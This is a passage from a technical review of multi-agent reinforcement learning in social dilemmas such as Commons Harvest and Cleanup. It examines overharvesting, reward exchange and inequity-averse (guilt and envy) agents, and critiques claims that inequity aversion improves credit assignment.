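Perolat and colleagues tracked the group with four measures. *Efficiency* is the total reward the agents collect per step, and *equality* describes how evenly they divide it. *Peace* is the average number of agents not in time-out. *Sustainability* is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Harvesting steadily through an episode of 1,000 steps gives a sustainability of about 500, while harvesting mostly at the start gives a much lower number.

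For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents first wandered at random and ate whatever they ran into. They gradually learned to head for the denser areas, and they soon stopped firing the beam because it brought them no benefit. The total harvest in this period was close to the highest the group ever achieved. Apples stayed plentiful because the agents were too clumsy to do much damage, not because they were holding back. They had to practise before they could overharvest, just as agents in Gathering had to practise before they could be aggressive.

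After about episode 900, the agents were so good at finding apples that they emptied the orchard around 500 steps into each episode, and no more apples could grow. This left them all worse off. At the low point, they gathered fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. An experimenter who saw only one agent's returns might have concluded that its learning algorithm had broken.

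The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500. Agents learned that when apples are scarce, removing a rival leaves more for themselves. With further training they fired at one another under less and less scarcity, and eventually even when apples were abundant. Peace kept falling, but efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their early levels, and the apples now lasted for the whole episode.

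### Why the recovery is exclusion

An agent in time-out can't eat, so frequent firing reduces the number of agents eating apples at any one time. If rivals hit each agent once for every 50 steps it spends in play, it is absent for 25 of every 75 steps, and twelve agents put about as much pressure on the apples as eight would. The agents still in play can keep eating as fast as they like. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to this fall in the effective population.

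A second experiment supports them. When the researchers disabled the beam and trained a group from the start, sustainability ended up considerably lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode. If long practice had been enough to teach restraint, this group should have recovered too. The beam probably didn't work as a punishment for greed, because an agent's policy depended only on its current view and it had no record of who had overeaten earlier.

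The researchers then gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to guard a territory, using the beam to drive the others out. It roamed over a smaller part of the map than they did but collected more apples. The other eleven depleted most of the map, while the apples inside the territory stayed healthy. Private property has a similar effect in economic theory, since an owner who can keep others out has a reason to protect the later harvest.

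This partly answers the question that the solitary control left open. On the large map, with eleven other learners nearby, an agent could still harvest sustainably once it had an area mostly to itself. Driving out the others changed the owner's incentive, but it also made the area more predictable and the effects of the owner's eating easier to detect. And a single agent eats less than a crowd, so the territory might have stayed healthy even if its owner never deliberately spared an apple.

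When every agent had a beam, walls determined who benefited. Perolat and colleagues built maps with the apples in separate regions and varied how many entrances each region had. Rewards were more unequal when a region had a single entrance, because one agent could guard it. The first agent to learn to do so took most of the apples for a while. The others eventually caught up when the regions were equally productive, but on a map with one richer region, the early leader kept its advantage. On maps with several entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no such advantage.

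The researchers compared policies that used the beam with policies that didn't, drawn from training after about 3,000 episodes. An agent always earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to use it. The group earned the most when five agents used the beam and seven didn't. With fewer beam users, too many agents were eating at once, and with more, the group lost more from the fighting than it gained from the lower pressure on the apples. These figures apply only to the learned policies, and twelve agents that knew how to spare apples might not have needed the beam.

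### Adding players one at a time

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* varied the group size in a version of the game Commons Harvest with four large and two small patches of apples. The agents learned by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each agent had its own network with some memory. The researchers started training with one player and added others one at a time up to seven, with 9,000 episodes at each stage. They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

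One player alone collected more apples than any larger group did in total. With two, three or four players, all five runs maintained good harvests, but with five or more players the harvest collapsed. Overeating at first raised an agent's reward, but once every agent overate, they quickly ate everything and were all worse off.

To measure how strong the conflict was, the researchers had the agents exchange rewards. Each of the $n$ players keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the others, so that player $i$ learns from

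$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The researchers took the seven-player groups that had collapsed and gradually lowered $s$, the share of its own reward that each agent kept. The total harvest averaged 208 when agents kept 46 per cent, 295 at 33 per cent, and 540 at 29 per cent, by which point all five runs had recovered. Sharing more than that did not help. Agents therefore had to give away about 70 per cent of their reward before cooperation reliably returned. At that level, an apple an agent ate itself was still worth two and a half times as much to it as an apple eaten by one other player.

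A simple calculation shows how the exchange changes the incentive. Suppose that eating an apple costs the group $L$ later apples, which the players would have shared equally, and ignore discounting. Eating brings the agent $s$. The later loss costs it $L/n$ whatever the value of $s$, because everyone loses the same amount and swapping shares of equal losses makes no difference. The agent should therefore hold back when

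$$s < \frac{L}{n}$$

With seven players and a threshold between 0.29 and 0.33, $L$ would be between about 2 and 2.3 apples. Agents that keep all of their reward have $s = 1$, so they should hold back only if $L$ exceeds the number of players. By these figures, the collapse should have happened with three players, but it happened with five. Several things could explain the difference. An agent that spares a patch may be the one most likely to eat from it later, which would give it more than an equal share of the benefit. The loss from one bite probably also depends on how many others are eating. And agents that learned restraint alone may keep it for a while in a group, even when it no longer benefits them.

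The researchers also took agents that had learned alone to harvest the orchard sustainably and placed them in groups of seven without the intermediate stages. These groups settled on cooperation only with enough reward exchange. Because the agents already had the skill, the incentive can explain why they failed without exchange, but an inability to learn can't. In a Schelling diagram built from the resulting policies, a defector earned more than a cooperator however many of the others cooperated, while each additional cooperator raised the group's total.

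The threshold depends partly on where training starts. Groups of agents that had trained alone also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more of their reward than the threshold allows, although they took longer. Groups that had already collapsed did not reliably recover when agents kept that much. In Clean Up, the threshold was between 0.25 and 0.29, slightly lower than in Commons Harvest. In one recorded Clean Up group, exchanging rewards led one agent to clean the river full-time, eating no apples and receiving a share of the others' rewards.

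Even when seven agents effectively pooled their rewards, each keeping one seventh of its own and sharing the rest, the group collected less than a single player on its own. It would have done better if six agents had stayed in an empty corner while the seventh harvested. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners. The credit-assignment problem that pooled rewards create in Clean Up may also contribute here.

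### How a larger group makes learning harder

Another game from the same experiments, Externality Mushrooms, has delayed rewards but little or no conflict of interest. A red mushroom gives 1 to the player who eats it. A green one gives 2, which all five players share equally. Eating either kind makes more of that colour grow, so a player who eats green gains again later, when others eat the additional green mushrooms. According to the researchers' analysis, eating green is the best choice even for a selfish player.

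PPO agents trained in the full group nevertheless ate almost only red mushrooms. They learned to eat green only when training began with one player and added the rest gradually. A green mushroom immediately gives its eater a reward of 2 when there is one player, 1 when there are two, and 0.4 when there are five. In a very small group, an agent can learn to eat green for the immediate reward and then discover the delayed benefit as the group grows. In a full group, the immediate reward favours red, so the agent has to discover green's delayed benefit without first learning to eat green for the immediate reward. Group size caused a failure of credit assignment here, whereas in Commons Harvest the selfish choice did bring the agent more reward.

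*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) uses a fishing game in which agents choose how many tons of fish to request each month. The remaining stock then doubles, up to a limit of 20 tons per agent. Taking 10 tons each from a full lake is sustainable indefinitely and yields 120 tons per agent in a year. In groups of both 5 and 200, independent Q-learners asked for more than 45 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month, ending with 20 tons each. Requesting a smaller catch takes no skill, and the damage appears the next month, so a long delay can't explain the result. However, the agents acted at random half the time during training, so an agent that held back would often have seen the others empty the lake anyway.

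When the agents learned from the group's average reward and explored less, groups of 5 kept fish in the lake all year and caught 113 tons each. Groups of 200 emptied it in the first month, even though no agent had a reason to take more than its share at the group's expense. One agent's request has only a small effect on the average of 200 rewards, and the other 199 requests vary at the same time. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), which studies deep reinforcement learners sharing a common resource, also reports that depletion becomes more likely as the problem grows. A larger group can therefore worsen both the incentive and the learning problem, so a collapse at some group size doesn't by itself show which one caused it.

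### Learners that never recover

The recovery that Perolat and colleagues observed also depends on the learning method. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained five PPO agents in the commons game, with apples as their only reward. The agents overharvested and never left the depletion phase, even with prolonged training, and the researchers report the same failure across different training settings. Deep Q-networks did reproduce the original recovery, but the researchers show only one run.

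They suggest that the contrast may come from the data each method learns from. PPO is *on-policy*, meaning that it updates from the current policy's latest experience and then discards it. Once every agent is greedy, all the new data comes from stripped orchards. A deep Q-network is *off-policy* and stores older experience, so it can keep learning from episodes where apples were still plentiful.

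This explanation is hard to reconcile with the timing of the original result. The depletion phase lasted about 600 episodes before the recovery began. If Perolat and colleagues used a store like the default one in Gathering, which held about 100 episodes, all the experience from before the depletion would have been gone long before the harvest improved. That experience would also have been more useful for learning restraint, but the agents learned to shoot one another.

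Exploration may be at least as important. The original Q-learners kept acting at random 10 per cent of the time. With eight actions to choose from, each agent fired the beam by accident about 12 times in 1,000 steps, even after it had learned that firing was useless. Twelve agents therefore fired about 150 accidental shots per episode, some of which removed a rival when apples were scarce. A PPO agent can reduce its probability of firing almost to zero while apples are plentiful, and then it rarely finds out that conditions have changed. Caftory and colleagues rewarded their agents for varied behaviour but reduced this bonus to a tenth of its starting value during training. Nobody has yet tested whether this difference in exploration explains the contrast.

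PPO agents can learn to harvest sustainably if their reward favours it. Caftory and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of two episodes had the better outcome for the group, then used that model to reward the agents instead of rewarding them for each apple eaten. These agents avoided depleting the apples. In one version, the model had learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others. PPO agents could therefore represent and learn the behaviour, so their failure with the original reward must have come from the incentive, the delay or a lack of exploration.

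Off-policy learning doesn't guarantee a recovery either. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) trained ten deep Q-learners in Harvest with a beam that temporarily removed its target, and averaged the results over ten runs. The agents' average return peaked near 67 apples early in training, then fell to about 50, with no reported recovery over 10,000 episodes. Sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, so the agents were eating most of their apples early in each episode. Too little training doesn't explain the lack of recovery, since Perolat and colleagues saw the harvest begin to rise after only 1,500 episodes. The two experiments used different maps, networks and numbers of agents, any of which could explain the different results.

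The orchard could have supported much larger harvests, and agents didn't need to drive one another out to get them. Agents in the same study that were also rewarded for a good reputation earned over 110 apples each, and they removed one another less often than the ordinary learners did. An agent lost reputation when others saw it eat one of the last two apples in view, so it was penalized soon after the act that destroys a patch.

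In some versions of Harvest, agents can't recover as the original ones did, by removing one another from the game. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained seven PPO agents with a beam that fines its target instead of removing it. The agents ate their apples early and earned half as much in total as agents that also gave weight to how well the others were doing, which on average ate theirs four times later in the episode. A narrow field of view can't explain the early eating, because every agent could see the whole map. A fine might deter an agent from eating, but it leaves that agent in the game, so a group with this beam has to learn some form of restraint if its apples are to last.

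## Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest

A beam that fines its target can discourage over-harvesting, but a selfish agent has little reason to fire it. The shooter loses reward with every hit, while the whole group benefits if the target then harvests less. To give agents a reason, Hughes and colleagues made them averse to unequal rewards in 2018 experiments. An agent with *disadvantageous inequity aversion*, or envy, loses reward when others earn more than it does. An agent with *advantageous inequity aversion*, or guilt, loses reward when it earns more than others. The researchers expected guilty agents to restrain themselves and envious agents to fine whoever got ahead.

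### The Fehr-Schmidt utility

The preference comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), set out to explain some puzzling findings about people. When a group relies on voluntary contributions, people free-ride. Yet once they can punish free-riders, cooperation holds up, even though punishing costs the punisher. Fehr and Schmidt showed that these findings fit together if some people care about equity. In their model, player $i$ in a group of $N$ values the payoffs $r_1, \dots, r_N$ at

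$$U_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\Big(\alpha_i \sum_{r_j > r_i}(r_j - r_i) + \beta_i \sum_{r_j < r_i}(r_i - r_j)\Big)$$

The first sum covers the players who earn more than player $i$ and is multiplied by the envy weight $\alpha_i$. The second covers those who earn less and is multiplied by the guilt weight $\beta_i$. Dividing by $N-1$ averages the comparisons over the other players.

Suppose someone has £10 and can give any part of it to a stranger. Each pound given away costs the giver £1 and narrows the gap between them by £2, so giving is worthwhile only if $2\beta > 1$, where $\beta$ is the giver's guilt weight. A person with $\beta$ above 0.5 splits the money equally, and a person with a lower $\beta$ keeps it all. In experiments of this kind, most people give between 10 and 50 per cent, so the model is better at explaining why people give than at predicting the amount.

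Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, although the evidence is mixed. Hughes and colleagues chose their weights by trying a range of values, not from studies of people, and got their strongest results with 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. A person with a guilt weight of 0.05 who was given £10 to share would keep it all. The same weight matters much more in Cleanup and Harvest, because an agent there can incur the penalty at every step instead of once.

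### Comparing players who are paid at different times

The formula assumes that all agents receive their rewards at the same moment, but agents in a grid world eat their apples at different times. Suppose that A eats an apple on every odd step and B eats one on every even step. They earn the same amount, but if B applies the formula step by step, it is behind by 1 on every odd step. If B never eats, it is still behind by 1 on every odd step and level on every even step. The step-by-step formula therefore gives B the same envy penalty whether it takes turns with A or gets nothing.

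Hughes and colleagues solved this by comparing totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Each agent $j$ has a *smoothed reward trace*, $e_j$, which changes at every step:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a setting that controls how quickly old rewards fade. The agent then learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{1}{N-1}\Big(\alpha_i \sum_{e_j^t > e_i^t}(e_j^t - e_i^t) + \beta_i \sum_{e_j^t < e_i^t}(e_i^t - e_j^t)\Big)$$

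If traces keep 90 per cent of their value at each step, in the long run B is behind by an average of 0.26 per step when it takes turns and 5 per step when it never eats, so the penalty now differs between the two cases.

The published formula has a misprint in the guilt term. Both traces in the second sum carry the other agent's label, so the formula never compares that agent with agent $i$. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the comparison in the direction shown above, the only direction that fits the description of guilt. An earlier draft, *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, differs from the published version by multiplying each trace by the agent's reward on the current step, so the penalties would disappear whenever no agent was eating apples.

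In the following example, agent A has a guilt weight of 0.05, agent B has an envy weight of 5, and traces keep 90 per cent of their value. The last two columns show the rewards the two agents learn from.

| Step | Who eats | A's trace | B's trace | A's reward with guilt | B's reward with envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | −5 |
| 2 | A | 1.9 | 0 | 0.905 | −9.5 |
| 3 | nobody | 1.71 | 0 | −0.086 | −8.55 |
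| 4 | B | 1.54 | 1 | −0.027 | −1.70 |

On step 4, for example, A is ahead by 0.54. B gains 1 from its apple but receives an envy penalty of 5 × 0.54 = 2.70.

Suppose B fines A on step 3 instead. A loses 50 and B loses 1. The formula counts these losses as rewards, so A's trace drops to −48.29 and B's to −1. B is now ahead, so it feels no envy and loses only the 1 for firing, instead of 8.55. On step 4 it gets the full value of its apple. A selfish agent would only lose by firing. A guilty agent would have even less reason to fire, because it would be 47 ahead of its target and lose another 2.4 to guilt on that step alone.

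Guilt from a single apple lingers as the trace fades. If an agent is ahead of everyone and stays there, the apple's value to it, after subtracting all the later guilt, is

$$1 - \frac{\beta}{1 - \gamma^2\lambda}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same 90 per cent trace, this comes to 0.54, so a guilt weight of 0.05 removes almost half of the apple's value. If the trace kept 96 per cent at each step, the apple would be worth nothing. The strength of guilt therefore depends on both the weight and how quickly traces fade.

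### A test with buttons

Hughes and colleagues also checked that the preference still worked as intended after they added the traces. They put two agents in separate rooms and gave one of them a button to press. In the first game, the agent on the left started with all the apples and could send any it had not yet eaten to the other room. In the second, it started with twice as many apples as its neighbour and could add more to the neighbour's room without giving up any of its own. In the third, the poorer agent on the right could destroy the richer agent's uneaten apples, but gained none itself.

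A selfish agent gains nothing by pressing any of these buttons, and the selfish learners behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in the first two games, even when this could only reduce their own supply of apples. Envious agents pressed the button that destroyed their neighbour's apples. These preferences can therefore produce both generosity and spite. But the games have no delayed harm, so they don't show whether either preference would help a group manage a shared resource.

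### Results in the two dilemmas

In their main experiments, Hughes and colleagues compared selfish groups with groups of five that included guilty or envious agents, training both in the same way. The selfish groups did poorly in both games.

Guilt made a large difference in Cleanup. When all five agents were guilty, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high collective return. Envy did not help in this game. In Harvest, guilt only slightly improved collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Envy improved them much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious.

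Hughes and colleagues plotted these results as curves, but *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists final collective rewards for their inequity-averse agents of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. These are presumably the best results in each game, so the Cleanup figure would be for guilt and the Harvest figure for envy. The later paper's own selfish agents, trained with the same algorithm, earned 89 and 485. On these figures, inequity aversion roughly tripled the reward in Cleanup and raised it by about half in Harvest. The comparison is approximate because the selfish agents came from separate experiments with their own tuning.

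According to the same paper, both it and the 2018 study also discarded Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples. Such runs can have a very high collective reward because one fewer agent is eating from the orchard. Discarding them prevents an agent's failure to learn from being mistaken for restraint, which it resembled early in training in the commons game.

### Why guilt worked in Cleanup

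Hughes and colleagues attribute the contrast to how easily agents can learn from each signal. In Cleanup, they argue, a guilty agent quickly learns that cleaning is the best way to reduce its guilt, because it grows apples for others to eat. In Harvest, guilt is a noisy guide to good behaviour because it depends on the exact layout of the apples, which changes quickly. An agent that picks sensibly from a dense patch can lose reward for getting ahead of the others, while an agent that is behind loses none for eating the last apple in a patch.

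The incentives alone don't obviously explain why guilt would work better in Cleanup than in Harvest. Suppose an agent is ahead of everyone, and its cleaning increases every agent's harvest by the same amount. The gaps between agents don't change, so it gets the full value of its own extra apples. But on the earlier assumptions, each apple it misses while at the river lowers its utility by only 0.54, so it should be willing to give up almost twice as many apples as a selfish agent would. The same calculation applies to sparing an apple in Harvest if everyone benefits equally. Guilt could still have more effect in Cleanup if selfish agents there were already closer to the point at which cooperation becomes worthwhile.

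The claim that cleaning is the quickest way to reduce guilt is less certain. An agent can also reduce its guilt by eating less and letting the others catch up, which doesn't require learning to clean. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Inequity-averse pairs shared rewards more equally than selfish pairs, scoring 0.60 against 0.34 on a scale where 1 means perfect equality, but they cleaned no more often. Wei and colleagues conclude that the free-riders mostly reduced inequality by leaving some apples to their partners.

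The inequity-averse pairs collected 0.14 apples per step on average, compared with 0.12 for selfish pairs, and their results varied widely between runs. The gain may have been small partly because selfish agents were already cleaning. In all ten selfish runs, one agent cleaned and the other did not. With only one partner, a cleaner can expect to eat a larger share of the apples it helps to grow than in a group of five, so it has more reason to clean even without guilt.

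Wei and colleagues may also have used a different preference. They describe their agents as averse to being either ahead or behind, based on rewards at the previous step. If they didn't smooth rewards over time, the penalty could not distinguish taking turns from getting nothing. Their experiment therefore casts doubt on the proposed explanation that guilt leads agents to clean, but it doesn't show that the five-agent result was wrong.

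### Why envy worked in Harvest

Envy helps in Harvest because it leads an agent to fine others. A fine arrives when and where an agent is over-harvesting, so that agent can learn that eating there was a mistake before the patch fails. Envy is triggered by another agent being ahead, whether or not that agent damaged the orchard, but an agent stripping a patch is likely to get ahead because it is eating quickly.

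The size of the fine helps to explain how a single envious agent can police four others. An apple gives a reward of 1 and a fine takes away 50, so picking an apple lowers an agent's expected reward once the chance of a fine is above 2 per cent. The envious agent can therefore ignore most of the greedy picking it sees and still make it unprofitable. It can also aim badly, since it loses no reward when it misses.

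The improvement probably doesn't come from restraint by the envious agent. When it is behind everyone, an apple brings it the usual reward of 1 and also reduces its envy for many steps. With an envy weight of 5 and the same 90 per cent trace, the apple is worth about 47 to it if it stays behind, which gives it a strong reason to eat even the last apple in a patch. Envy can therefore protect the orchard only if the fines restrain the other agents enough to make up for this, or if the envious agent gets ahead another way, such as by fining the others.

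Two-player groups again showed no improvement. In Harvest, Wei and colleagues recorded 0.43 apples per step for inequity-averse pairs and 0.49 for selfish ones. They trained each method with one random seed, so the difference may be due to chance. Two players also put less pressure on the orchard than five do, so policing may help less.

Hughes and colleagues argue that fines in Cleanup may push agents to try new behaviour but don't make cleaning more attractive. An agent fined in the orchard can respond by moving away or eating less, but neither clears the river, so it would still have to discover cleaning by chance.

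Envy also gives agents a direct reason not to clean. A cleaner falls behind while it is away from the orchard, and its work produces apples for others to eat. In a group of five, each apple eaten by an agent who is ahead of the cleaner immediately reduces the cleaner's reward by 1.25, with further reductions on later steps as the trace fades. If nobody cleans, no apples grow and nobody gets ahead, so there is no envy. The failure of envy in Cleanup could therefore come from this incentive as well as from the difficulty of learning to clean.

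### Wasted rewards and exploited agents

Envious agents protected the apples in Harvest, but their fines consumed much of the reward. Each successful shot reduces the combined reward of the shooter and target by 51, so ten fines cancel out the reward from 510 apples. In the experiments, the envious groups' collective return was therefore far lower than the number of apples they ate. Hughes and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments also waste a lot on punishment.

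Guilty agents solved Cleanup without these losses, but only when most of the group was guilty. Guilt affects only guilty agents who are ahead, so it can't restrain a selfish agent that stays in the orchard and benefits from other agents' cleaning. A lone guilty agent among four selfish ones will seldom be far ahead, so its guilt rarely gives it a reason to clean, and if it does clean, it helps the others overtake it. With the same trace as before, guilt reduces the value of an apple by 0.46 for an agent ahead of all four others, but by only 0.11 for an agent ahead of just one.

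It is also unclear why the two cleaners in an all-guilty group keep cleaning. If they earn less than the three agents in the orchard, they have no guilt towards them. Perhaps the other three leave enough fruit to make cleaning worthwhile, because guilt makes each apple less valuable to them. The cleaners would then depend on everyone else being guilty, which would also explain why a mixed group fails.

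Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2018), one reviewer asked whether this makes guilt a bad idea for a designer who controls only some of the agents. The reviewer added that a study of how such preferences might evolve should show what each type earns in a mixed group, because evolution would favour the type that earns more. The published results are mostly group totals. In Harvest, for example, a single envious agent loses reward with every successful shot while the other four share the healthier orchard, and the group total doesn't show whether it does better or worse than they do. Another reviewer thought the results looked cherry-picked and doubted they would extend beyond the chosen games, but raised the paper's score after reading the reply.

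The method also requires every agent to see every other agent's smoothed reward at each step. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* argues that this may be unrealistic and proposes rewarding agents for influencing what others do instead. In one version, each agent predicts the others' behaviour from their past actions, without seeing their rewards. These agents earned 392 in Cleanup, more than the 275 listed for inequity aversion, but 588 in Harvest, less than the 750 listed for inequity aversion.

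Even when agents can see all the rewards, they can't tell from them who did the work. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi object that inequity aversion treats a cleaner and a free-rider alike if they have earned the same amount. In their version, each agent estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much every other agent has changed its surroundings, and multiplies that agent's trace by the estimate. They report 54 per cent more total reward than ordinary inequity aversion in Cleanup and 39 per cent more in Harvest.

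Some of this improvement may come simply from more guilt and less envy overall, even if the adjustment fails to identify who contributed. Multiplying the others' traces by a number below 1 makes them look poorer, so an agent feels guilt even when it is level with them or slightly behind, and its envy weakens. The adjustment also makes no difference for a cleaner that has eaten nothing, because its trace is zero however much it has cleaned.

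## Does inequity aversion improve credit assignment? The delayed-signal test

Hughes and colleagues claim that inequity aversion helped the groups in Cleanup and Harvest both by changing which behaviour earned an agent the most and by making the results of that behaviour easier to learn. They argue that it helps learning because inequity appears early. A greedy agent gets ahead as soon as it starts eating, so guilt lowers its reward long before apples become scarce. The others fall behind at the same moment, so envious agents have a reason to fine it straight away. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system", which means agents don't have to link an action to its distant consequences.

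Their confidence in this claim varies. They present it as a finding in the abstract, but in the results section they write only that the data suggest it and that it is plausible. In a version of the work for another conference, *Inequity aversion improves credit assignment in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Hughes and colleagues (2018) put the claim in the title and wrote that they had shown it.

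### Delivering guilt and envy late

The main evidence is an experiment in which guilty agents in Cleanup and envious agents in Harvest received their penalties some time after the inequality that caused them.

The delay removed the benefit in both games. A delayed guilt signal no longer improved collective return in Cleanup. In Harvest, where the measure was apples eaten, a delayed envy signal no longer led to effective policing. The paper shows these results as training curves, and its text doesn't state how long the delays were or how large the effects were.

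So the added signal has to be prompt, but the same is true of almost any reward. If an experimenter rewarded agents for each apple several hundred steps late, they might never learn to pick apples. That failure would not show that apples work by improving credit assignment. Hughes and colleagues therefore need a further argument to connect the result to the reason selfish agents fail, and they offer one in an appendix.

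### The short-term payoff analysis

The appendix describes a large group over a period too short for any later harm to appear. A cooperator earns $c$ and a defector earns a larger amount, $d$, whatever the others do. If a share $p$ of the group cooperates, the average payoff is $d - p(d-c)$.

Guilt doesn't affect cooperators, because they are never ahead. A defector is ahead of the average by $p(d-c)$, so a guilt weight of $\beta$ reduces its payoff to

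$$\tilde{D} = d - \beta p(d-c)$$

Cooperation pays more than this when

$$p > \frac{1}{\beta}$$

With a guilt weight of 2, for example, more than half of the group must already be cooperating. The appendix calls this weight $\alpha$ and the envy weight $\beta$, the reverse of the paper's main text, whose notation the formulas here follow. The main text reports the best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. A reader who misses the swap could put 5 into the appendix's guilt formula and get a threshold of 20 per cent. The guilt weight is actually 0.05, which gives a threshold of 2,000 per cent, so even a group made up entirely of cooperators would not be enough.

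Envy works differently. It costs a cooperator $\alpha_C(1-p)(d-c)$ for being behind, but it also leads cooperators to fine defectors. The appendix assumes that these fines are proportional to how far cooperators are behind, so that they cost a defector $\alpha_D(1-p)(d-c)$, with $\alpha_D$ larger than $\alpha_C$. Cooperation then pays more when

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha_D - \alpha_C}$$

If the difference between the two weights is 2, agents do better by cooperating as long as fewer than half of the group cooperate. Above that share, cooperators are too close to the average to fine anyone much, and defecting is better again. Policing can therefore start cooperation but can't make it universal. Guilt can sustain cooperation only in a group that already cooperates.

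Hughes and colleagues use this difference to explain their results. They argue that agents in Cleanup first learn to cooperate, so there are enough cooperators for guilt to be effective, whereas agents in Harvest first learn to defect, so there is defection for policing to correct. Their account of Cleanup is debatable, because agents early in training clean too poorly to earn much reward from it.

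The policing formula also makes the fines heaviest when nobody cooperates, which is a flaw because cooperators are supposed to impose them. One reviewer of Hughes and colleagues' paper asked why the payoffs should be linear in the number of cooperators. They are linear because $c$ and $d$ are treated as constants. In Cleanup $c$ and $d$ are not constant, because a defector in a barren orchard earns nothing and $d$ depends on how much cleaning others have done.

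### How smoothing strengthens guilt

A guilt weight of 0.05 can still satisfy the condition, because agents compare smoothed reward traces instead of the rewards from a single step. Suppose one agent steadily earns $\Delta$ more per step than another. The gap between their traces grows towards

$$\Delta\left(1 + \gamma\lambda + (\gamma\lambda)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ the trace decay. Smoothing therefore multiplies the guilt weight:

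$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

Hughes and colleagues describe $\lambda$ only as an adjustable setting. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) provides an illustrative value of 0.975. It uses the same two games but does not also multiply the trace by the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.975$, traces keep 96.5 per cent of their value at each step, and a weight of 0.05 acts like a weight of about 1.4. The table compares this retention rate with the 90 per cent from the earlier examples and the 97.5 per cent implied by Wang and colleagues' formula.

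| Trace kept per step | Multiplier | A weight of 0.05 acts like | Cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.5 | no share is enough |
| 96.5% | 28.8 | 1.4 | more than 70% |
| 97.5% | 40 | 2.0 | more than 50% |

Guilt of this weight can make cooperation worthwhile in the short term only if traces keep more than 95 per cent of their value at each step. The appendix's argument therefore depends on the trace decay rate, which the appendix doesn't mention.

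Even with slow decay, the analysis doesn't reproduce what happened in Cleanup, where two of the five guilty agents did most of the cleaning. In a group this small, $p$ becomes the share of cooperators among an agent's four companions. Each cleaner has one other cleaner among its companions, so it would prefer cleaning only if its effective guilt weight were above 4. Each of the other three agents has two cleaners among its companions, so it would stay in the orchard only if its effective weight were below 2. No single weight satisfies both conditions. Perhaps the three agents in the orchard were also holding back. Or perhaps the cleaners were working for the apples that would grow later, which would mean they had learned the kind of delayed consequence that guilt was meant to make unnecessary to learn.

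The warning also takes time to build up. Suppose an agent that is ahead of all four others eats an apple. With the illustrative settings, the guilt penalty from that apple is only 0.05 on the same step. If the agent stays ahead, the total penalty reaches 1.13 (discounting keeps it below 1.4), but it takes about 48 steps to exceed the apple's value of 1. The agent still has to connect eating with dozens of small losses. These should be easier to learn about than missing apples, though, because they begin at once and every agent can see everyone's traces. The critic can learn to predict future guilt from the size of the agent's lead.

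### What the delay result leaves open

A problem with the delay test is that it weakened the preference as well as delaying it, unless the researchers increased the penalty to compensate. An agent discounts a late penalty just as it discounts a late apple. A delay of only 12 steps would reduce the total guilt from 1.13 to just under 1, so eating would become worthwhile again even for an agent that understood the penalty perfectly. A delay of 100 steps would reduce the guilt to 37 per cent of its original value.

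A late penalty can also discourage the wrong action. Suppose an agent eats for a while and then walks to the river to clean. If the guilt penalty arrives while it is cleaning, its learning rule may make cleaning less likely. Late guilt could then be worse than no guilt, and this result would be little evidence of how well agents learn from ordinary delayed consequences.

Even without these complications, the result would fit two accounts of why selfish agents fail in Cleanup. One is that they would earn more in the long run by cleaning but can't discover this, so guilt helps them learn what is already in their interest. The other is that they earn more by staying in the orchard, and guilt gives them a reason to clean that they didn't have before. They would still need to learn which actions reduce the guilt, so delaying it would impair learning in this case too.

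Hughes and colleagues' Schelling diagrams support the second account, because defecting almost always earned more reward than cooperating over a whole episode, at least against the policies in those diagrams. The solitary harvester in the commons game also handled long regrowth delays when it bore all the harm from overeating, although it faced a simpler learning problem than a group does.

In Harvest, the delay instead affected how agents learn to police others. An envious agent has to discover that fining an agent that is ahead reduces its own envy, and if the relief comes late, it may never learn when to fine. Selfish agents have no such relief to discover. The failure of delayed envy therefore doesn't show whether agents that overeat can connect their eating with the later loss of apples. An experimenter could come closer to testing that by keeping envy prompt and delaying the fines that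 reach the overeaters.

### Rewards that ease learning without changing the goal

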